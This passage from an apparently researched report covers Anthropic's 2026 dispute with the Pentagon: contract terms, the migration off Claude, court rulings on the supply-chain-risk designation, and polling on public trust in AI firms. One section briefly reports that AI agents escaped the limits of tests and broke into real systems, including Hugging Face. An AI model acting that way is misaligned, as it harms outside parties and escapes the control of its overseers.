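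Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems in February, before the deadline. Google's April agreement reportedly allowed "any lawful government purpose". It stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, had agreed to put their technology on classified networks for lawful operational use.

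The industry settled the matter with wording like Google's, which permits "any lawful use" and covers the two uses that Anthropic ruled out only in a statement of intent. That statement lets a company tell its staff that it shares the concern, but it doesn't limit the "any lawful use" term. If the Pentagon decided that a particular system had appropriate oversight, Google would have no contractual way to disagree.

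The companies might have bargained for more if they had acted together, as the February letter urged. But each had reason to doubt that the others would hold out, and the first to sign stood to gain the work of the company that had refused. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to agree on terms for a customer. A formal pact would have needed lawyers and taken months, but Hegseth had given Anthropic three days.

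### Moving the work off Claude

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported on 4 March that Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. The military kept using them in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Later that month the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). That status gives a system steadier funding, and it tied the military more closely to a platform whose AI supplier it was trying to replace.

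By early June the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, Fortune (2026) reported. Grok and ChatGPT became available for unclassified work on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

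The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline for removing Anthropic's products. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about the last tenth of the classified work was on track to follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

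Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He is not an impartial judge, because he had held xAI stock and had led the campaign against Anthropic. One official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent anonymously that it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the systems more than the models, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the tools to their email.

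Anthropic had some bargaining power over the seven months, but it shrank with each workflow the Pentagon moved off Claude. An official had said in February that the Pentagon needed the company "now", and the length of the migration supports that. The Pentagon kept using Claude throughout, though, so Anthropic's refusal never left the military without a model.

It is harder to tell whether the refusal prevented anything, because the Pentagon's uses of the new models are classified. Claude had been running in Maven under terms that already banned the two disputed uses, so most of the work that moved to OpenAI and xAI was work Anthropic had been willing to do, including finding targets for humans to approve. Anthropic gave up influence over all of that work to keep a ban on two uses the Pentagon denied wanting. If the Pentagon ever does want those uses, Anthropic can be sure that the military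 will not be using Claude for them.

The next company to refuse will have even less power, because a department that runs three or four models can drop one in weeks. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that "the number one idea is to get multiple models".

### Bills in Congress

Congress could have turned one company's limits into rules for every AI company, but its defence leaders first urged a settlement. Four senators who oversee the military and its budget, two from each party, wrote privately to both sides on 27 February. A week later a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, asked Congress to examine the designation. They objected to the government using a tool meant for foreign adversaries against an American company over a contract.

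Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. It would bar the Defense Department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon. Only the first two bans are Anthropic's red lines. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, said he was drafting a similar bill.

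A law like this would bind every supplier and come from elected legislators, but its value would depend on how it defined its terms. A ban on "mass surveillance" that still let the military buy records of Americans' movements would not cover the practice Amodei had described to Michael.

Slotkin's party was in the minority in both chambers, and a minority senator's bill rarely gets its own vote. Such proposals usually go into the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Slotkin sits on the Senate committee that writes the act's first draft, so she could offer the limits as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 act. The amendment still needed Republican votes, and Republican leaders were reluctant to be seen siding with Anthropic against the president.

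Polls made it somewhat safer for Republican senators to support human control of lethal force, since most of their voters favoured it and objected only to a company having the authority to insist on it. A bill that never mentions Anthropic would avoid that objection. But the polls gave the senators no reason to hurry, and a senator who let the amendment fail might get few complaints from voters.

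Congress could also act on the designation itself by rewriting the statutes it rests on. In October Anthropic was still asking judges to remove the designation.

### Election money and the officials' own voters

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November midterm elections, mostly over how strictly to regulate AI rather than whether companies can refuse the state. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light federal regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million on 12 February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. That was two weeks before Amodei's refusal, so the gift cannot have been a response to the Pentagon's punishment.

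Both sides cared mainly about who would regulate AI developers and whether federal law should override state law. Limits on what the military may do with AI are a separate question, and an AI company might not want new laws on it. By then, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all signed agreements that would become more complicated if Congress banned some of the uses those agreements allowed.

The officials who had punished Anthropic also showed little sign of regret. In June, Hegseth boasted that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved him right. He had little to fear from his own party's voters, few of whom had sided with Anthropic against him in March.

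## What the courts protected, March to December 2026

Neither Congress nor his own party's voters penalized Hegseth for punishing Anthropic, so the company had to seek protection in court. By December 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about the supply chain risk designation. They agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but disagreed on how much further the government could go in acting against a supplier that had refused it.

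### One label, two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it feared that a globalised computer industry would give enemies a way into military networks. That law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government computing much more broadly, and the head of any executive agency can use it.

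Companies challenge designations under the 2010 law in a district court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days from the notice to file one (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a challenge in each court on 9 March.

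| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the government can close to the supplier | National security systems | Government information technology in general |
| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, but an agency can delay it if national security is urgent |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
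| Latest ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |

The wording "any person", rather than "an adversary", helped the government in Washington because an American company with a Top Secret clearance could argue that it was not an adversary but could hardly deny being a person.

### The spring rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, granted Anthropic an injunction 17 days after it sued. Her order suspended Trump's instruction to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the order.

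Anthropic also gained from concessions the government's lawyers made in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department accepted that defence contractors could use Claude for their other customers. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic, but they would not agree to an order blocking it.

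On 8 April, however, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they considered the case, though they agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war, and sided with the government. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) published long extracts from the order.

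MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the 2018 designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of defence contracts. That explains how the Pentagon's chief technology officer could say, after Lin's injunction, that the ban still stood, a statement recalled in The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. But civilian agencies were free to buy from Anthropic again.

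Anthropic's commercial success complicated its legal case. The government told Lin that news stories about the company's growing revenue in April and June showed the label had caused no real stigma. Lin gave the stories little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the label. But a fast-growing company will struggle to convince judges that it needs urgent help, so the customers who rewarded Anthropic for its refusal may also have made its losses look less serious.

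### Lin's finding of retaliation

Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, as Lawfare's Roger Parloff noted in his coverage of the July hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California published her judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

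Government lawyers argued that the case involved no speech, only a position in a contract negotiation. Lin replied that Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, and that speech on a public question is still protected during a negotiation. She relied partly on *Janus*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about union fees, in which the justices treated bargaining over public employees' pay as a matter of great public concern.

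The officials' words gave Lin unusually direct evidence of motive. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth complained of "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum justifying the designation, Emil Michael treated the company's decision to "publicly spat" with the department as a reason to distrust it. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and granted its security clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press.

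The government's best reply was that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This argument has some force, because Anthropic had campaigned publicly on AI safety for years and was punished only after it rejected the Pentagon's terms. Lin found the argument unproven, partly because government lawyers had said in another filing that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. On that reasoning, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

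The government's later conduct also weakened its case. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. News reports said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

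### Due process and the 2010 law

Lin also ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before punishing it. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government both damages someone's reputation and takes away a legal right. Her example was a 1971 Supreme Court case about a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbade others to sell them alcohol. The designation publicly labelled Anthropic a danger and removed its right to compete for federal work.

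Anthropic did not learn the reasons for the label until it sued. Lin thought an earlier chance to reply could have changed the outcome, because the company could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to deployed models. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

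Lin concluded that Congress was worried about covert sabotage when it passed the 2010 law, not about a supplier that argued openly about its contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so only "trust" distinguished Anthropic. She thought the law would have no limits if it covered any supplier an official found difficult to trust.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his letters to them contained no such explanation. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

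Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had not taken part or had not taken final action. The government asked for a seven-day pause before her permanent injunction took effect. She refused because the government had complied with the March order for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

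The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems, or having its contractors use it there, created a risk the 2018 Act covers.

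At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had both suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the label. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The military has reason to worry about a supplier that openly objects to some uses of its product. If the product fails, commanders cannot easily tell an ordinary error from a refusal the supplier trained into it. Officials have to decide whether to take that risk before anything goes wrong, and they know much more about military operations than judges do. The majority thought weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic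 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

But every large language model is unpredictable, including those that replaced Claude, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only one supplier. Anthropic differed from the others in insisting on two limits and defending them publicly. Lin had treated the Pentagon's distrust as evidence of retaliation, whereas Katsas and Rao were willing to count it as a reason for caution.

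The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution. If the risk alone justified excluding Claude, the government could argue that it would have excluded it regardless of what Amodei told the press. The two rulings still conflict on the facts, because Lin found that the speech had caused the punishment.

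Henderson thought Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, and at the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". The panel did not split along party lines. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading. He argued that Congress's words showed which threats it had in mind. Courts often begin with ordinary meaning, so consulting a dictionary is not a mistake in itself, but it becomes a problem if the ordinary meaning of a broad word such as "manipulate", in the 2018 Act's definition, covers a supplier that openly tells its customer what it will not allow.

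### How far a refusing company is safe

Lin's judgment did not require the government to buy anything, as MeriTalk emphasised. No court suggested that Anthropic could keep both the contract and its two limits if the Pentagon objected to the limits. A company that refuses therefore has to be able to survive without the government's business, even if it wins every case.

The courts gave the most protection against the measures that went furthest beyond the contract. The government's lawyers could not defend the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and Lin's ruling protected the company's sales to civilian agencies. Its exclusion from defence work stayed in place. Anthropic could withstand that, but a firm that depends on defence contracts, such as Anduril, might not survive it. The threat of action under the 2018 Act might be enough to keep such a firm from refusing the government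 anything.

Lin's finding of retaliation would also be hard to repeat against a more careful government. She distinguished the case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which federal employees' unions lost a retaliation claim against Trump. The executive order they challenged had a genuine national security basis, and the hostile remarks appeared only in the talking points issued with it. A defence secretary who wrote a neutral memorandum and posted nothing about it on social media would leave much less evidence of the motive that Lin found in Hegseth's post.

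Going public provoked the designation, but it also gave Anthropic its best claim against the designation. Lin held that the Constitution also protected what the company told the Pentagon in private, but much of her evidence of motive was the officials' anger at the publicity. Companies that refuse quietly may avoid that anger, but if they are punished anyway, they will find it harder to prove the motive.

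The America First Policy Institute backed the government, but in its response to Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier that becomes part of military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". That objection supports replacing Anthropic, but not the wider punishment.

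### Public debate in the judges' reasoning

Public debate helped Anthropic in San Francisco. Lin began her March ruling, published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by saying that the case touched on "an important public debate", which she declined to settle. Her August judgment depended on the subject being one of public concern and on Anthropic having tried to reach the general public. She did not consider which side the public took, so an unpopular company making the same argument would have had the same protection.

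She also found that letting the punishment stand would harm the public by discouraging people from speaking. That was a legal judgment about free speech, and she gave no weight to polls. The D.C. Circuit majority based its decision on the secretary's authority, which does not depend on public approval of how he uses it.

Briefs from outside supporters influenced Lin. She cited 38 employees of AI companies, who warned that the punishment would chill professional debate, and trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. She used both as evidence that the government's actions would deter others from speaking, which Anthropic had to prove.

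In Washington, outside support was even more one-sided, and Anthropic still lost. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen briefs for the company and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included a group of former senior national security officials and another of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Harold Koh, a former chief legal adviser to the State Department, was one of the lawyers for the first group. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the ACLU and the libertarian Cato Institute also supported the company. The former officials could tell the judges that people who had run the armed forces did not regard the label as a normal security measure. But the majority left the assessment of risk to the secretary in office, an approach that gives little weight to the views of past secretaries.

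### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had denied it the warning and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's judgment and with earlier rulings by the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's view that other American firms would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

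Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought this one had a good chance because the full D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the full court let such rulings stand. Still, the panel was split and another court had reached a conflicting judgment, which makes the petition stronger than most.

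The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no order on it had appeared by early December. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was before the Ninth Circuit, on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about whether the government retaliated, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take the case.

The Pentagon had already replaced Claude in most of its classified work when the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a complete victory would come too late for Anthropic to keep its position there. A win would lift the label and let Anthropic compete for defence contracts again, but the Pentagon could still insist on an "any lawful use" term.

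## What low trust does to a company's ability to refuse, June to December 2026

In 2026 most Americans had little trust in the companies that make AI. Neither federal court considered how many people trusted Anthropic, but customers, employees and legislators can. Low trust might leave a refusing company without defenders, since people could dismiss its reasons as marketing. But people who distrust AI companies often distrust the government too, and some dislike AI enough to welcome any limit on it.

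### Where trust stood in 2026

Bentley University and Gallup regularly ask Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust had risen for the previous two years, and it was still higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024. It fell much more among adults under 30 than among older adults.

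| Bentley-Gallup question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly, all adults | 31% | 27% |
| Same, Republicans | 41% | 35% |
| Same, adults under 30 | 30% | 20% |
| No trust at all, adults under 30 | 29% | 41% |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 31% | 39% |
| Same, adults under 30 | 36% | 47% |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) dates the 2026 interviews to 4–11 May, about two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If Anthropic's refusal raised trust in the industry, the effect was too small to stop trust from declining. The survey question asks about "businesses", which include shops and employers that use AI, so it is only a rough guide to trust in AI developers.

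Opinion of AI itself was worse. Roser compared five surveys that used probability samples and found more negative than positive answers in every one. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Familiarity did not seem to increase trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that the share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68% in a year, while trust in AI remained low and largely unchanged.

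Some people who dislike AI still like a company that sells it. Marquette Law School (2026) surveyed 982 adults in April, and 70% said AI was bad for society. In the same poll, 56% had a favourable opinion of Google, so at least 26% of the sample held both views. Only 28% had a favourable opinion of Meta. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain had a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

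### Anthropic and OpenAI

The best comparison of the two companies is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios (2026) published the ranking on 19 May, with Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while the two groups' ratings of Anthropic differed by one point. In 2024 the gap for OpenAI was one point.

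We can't tell whether the refusal earned Anthropic its high place, because Harris included the company for the first time that year (Washington Times, 2026) and there is no earlier figure to compare. The dispute may have made Anthropic prominent enough to qualify. Harris also asks people to rate companies they know, and many people did not know Anthropic. When Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of, 51% picked Claude and 90% picked ChatGPT. The people who could rate Anthropic were probably more interested in technology than average.

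The one-point gap between the parties is surprising because Republicans had sided heavily with Hegseth in March. Harris measures a company's overall reputation, including its products, so a Republican could admire Claude and still think Anthropic was wrong to refuse the Pentagon.

An August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab found that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Young adults had been among the strongest opponents of military AI in the spring, so many of them presumably agreed with Amodei's limits without trusting him. Some may not have known who he was, and people often say they do not trust a stranger.

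### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents that became public in July and August, in which AI models escaped the limits of a test and acted against real systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun their ability to control it.

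Quinnipiac's polls give the clearest comparison across these events. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again in September, after the break-in, the share was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Other autumn polls gave mixed results. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a change in either share would be about 4.4 points, so the 6-point fall in unfavourable views is only just outside it. YouGov's *Many Americans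 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described the opposite trend in September. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

The incidents might have changed opinion less than experts expected because the public was more afraid of people misusing AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A company that refuses to let its AI be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons is trying to restrict human uses of AI, so its refusal is closer to the larger worry.

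After the incidents, Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The spring polls asked about companies' right to set limits but these autumn questions did not, so it is unclear whether the incidents changed opinion on that right. They could have increased support for it, since there is good reason to keep a model that ignores its instructions away from weapons, as Anthropic had argued, or reduced it, since companies that lose control of their own agents look less qualified to tell the military what is safe.

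### Does distrust make a refusal look self-serving?

Many Americans doubt AI companies' motives but don't think profit or power explains everything. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. It found that 78% thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought both. Companies also reveal little that would settle these doubts. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said businesses were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

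In experiments published in the Journal of Consumer Psychology in 2006, Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz had people read about disliked companies supporting good causes. The support improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere and damaged it when they did not. People were most suspicious when the cause was closely tied to the company's business and they had learned about the support from the company itself. The damage disappeared when the company spent more on the cause than on advertising it.

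By those findings, Anthropic's refusal should have aroused suspicion. The company sells itself as the careful AI developer, so a stand on AI safety helps its brand, and Amodei announced the stand himself. But the public also learned of it from Trump and Hegseth, who did not want to promote Anthropic, and the punishment made it easier to believe that the company was being harmed by its position. Experiments on charitable donations are an imperfect guide here because donations rarely provoke government retaliation.

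Suspicion of a company's motives also seems to have had little effect on support for the limits it sets. In YouGov's poll during the dispute, people who expected AI to harm society backed companies' right to restrict the military by a wide margin, though they had more reason than most to distrust an AI company. An experiment in the Marquette poll is consistent with this. It asked a random half of the sample about the costs and benefits of data centres built by "tech companies like Google and Meta", and the other half about data centres built by "companies". The share who said the costs outweighed the benefits was 72% when the question named the two firms, one of them widely disliked, and 67% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

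Low trust may hurt a company more when it needs people to act on its behalf than when it only needs them to agree. Someone who agrees with a safety limit but thinks it is partly a sales pitch can easily tell a pollster they support it, but has less reason to phone a senator when the government punishes the company.

### Does distrust of the government cancel it out?

Americans trusted the government only slightly more than the companies. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, before the dispute became public. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing such a low figure for its own industry.

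CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also found that majorities of Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, and that Republicans were divided.

Public support for Anthropic's refusal in the spring apparently depended much more on what people thought of the government making the demand than on what they thought of AI companies. Democrats sided with Anthropic against Hegseth by an enormous margin, while most Republicans sided with Hegseth. Yet Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI more than Democrats or independents did, and Axios reported that they were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies.

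That comparison cannot separate distrust of the government from party loyalty, which were almost the same thing in 2026. Party mattered less before the dispute. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by only three points on how heavily the government should be involved in AI for national security, the smallest gap among the eight policy areas YouGov asked about.

Distrust of the government can therefore make up for distrust of a company, but only among people who distrust the administration in power. A company that refuses a Democratic president might draw most of its support from Republicans.

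### Does a costly refusal earn trust?

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal a hidden quality if people who lack that quality would not find the action worthwhile. Employers may learn something from a difficult degree, for example, if less able students would struggle to finish it. In the same way, refusing a contract can reveal that a company cares about safety if a company that only pretended to care would have signed.

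The company has to stand to lose a lot when it makes the decision, even if things turn out well later. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, but Hegseth had also threatened its business with every defence contractor. The company could not have known in February that its sales would boom. People judging it in December saw a rich company whose refusal had brought it publicity, so the decision might have looked much less costly to them.

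Studies of companies that take political positions suggest that they gain support mostly among people who already agree. In a field experiment published in 2019, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel told some respondents that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had opposed an Indiana religious-freedom law that critics said would allow discrimination against gay people. They then asked about buying Apple products. Learning of Cook's position raised people's stated intention to buy, mainly among supporters of same-sex marriage. Stated intentions are a weak measure, because people can express support for a company without spending anything.

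In experiments published in 2020, Chris Hydock, Neeru Paharia and Sean Blair found that taking a political side tended to help brands with a small market share and hurt those with a large one. People react more strongly against a company they disagree with than in favour of one they agree with, but a small brand has few customers to lose and many potential ones to win. Marquette found in April that 6% of adults had used Claude in the past month, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. By that reasoning, Anthropic could offend a third of the country and lose few customers, whereas OpenAI would have risked losing many more with a similar refusal.

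Political enthusiasm for a brand can fade quickly. In July 2020 the head of Goya Foods, which sells beans and other Latin American groceries, praised President Trump. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters urged people to buy more. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found in household purchase data that sales rose by 22%, because the buyers outweighed the boycotters, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. The same researchers found that a boycott of Bud Light in 2023, after the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer, cut its sales by about 28% over the next three months. Drinkers could easily switch to another beer, but ease of switching does not guarantee a lasting boycott. ChatGPT was also easy to replace, and its users mostly came back within days.

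Shareholders may be less forgiving than customers. In a 2020 paper in the Journal of Marketing, Yashoda Bhagwat and colleagues studied 293 cases of political activism by 149 companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell further when the position differed from the views of the company's customers, employees and state legislators. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it refused the Pentagon, but a listed company would have had to explain the decision to investors who could sell the same day.

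The research gives good reason to expect that a refusal will win over some customers, but much less reason to expect that it will raise trust in general. Anthropic's record fits this, since its reputation ranking was excellent two months after the punishment, but most young adults did not trust Amodei five months after it. To measure the effect properly, a pollster would need to have asked the same people about Anthropic before and after February, or to tell a random half of a sample about the refusal before asking everyone how much they trust the company.

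### Does distrust lead people to want laws instead?

Americans clearly prefer outside rules for AI companies to self-regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% wanted the government to set safety standards and check whether companies met them, while 24% wanted companies to write their own standards and evaluate themselves. Support for government-led standards was 67% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 57% among independents. The question included an argument for each side, including the view that AI companies understand the technology best.

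Quinnipiac's September poll found even broader support for independent standards, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet them even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed. Respondents had to weigh safety against speed, but did not have to choose between companies and the government.

Support for regulation was weaker when the question mentioned foreign competition. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 43% thought light regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% worried more that strict rules might let a country like China take the lead.

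It is harder to show that distrust causes the demand for regulation. Party differences support the idea. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from a survey in February and March, reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, the more trusting party, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Anthropic's survey contains strong evidence against it. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. People who trust AI companies can still want someone to check them.

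Distrust may have more influence on which kind of outside control people choose. When Anthropic asked respondents to pick up to three steps that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, legal liability for harm came first with 47%, while 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability makes the company pay if something goes wrong, without requiring people to trust a regulator beforehand. But it would do little to prevent secret military uses, because victims could not sue over something they never learned about.

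None of these polls suggests that people want companies to drop their own limits while they wait for a law. A company might therefore lose less support because of distrust if it presented a red line as temporary and asked Congress to replace it with a law. That would also answer the objection that nobody elected the company to decide.

### What national security practitioners think

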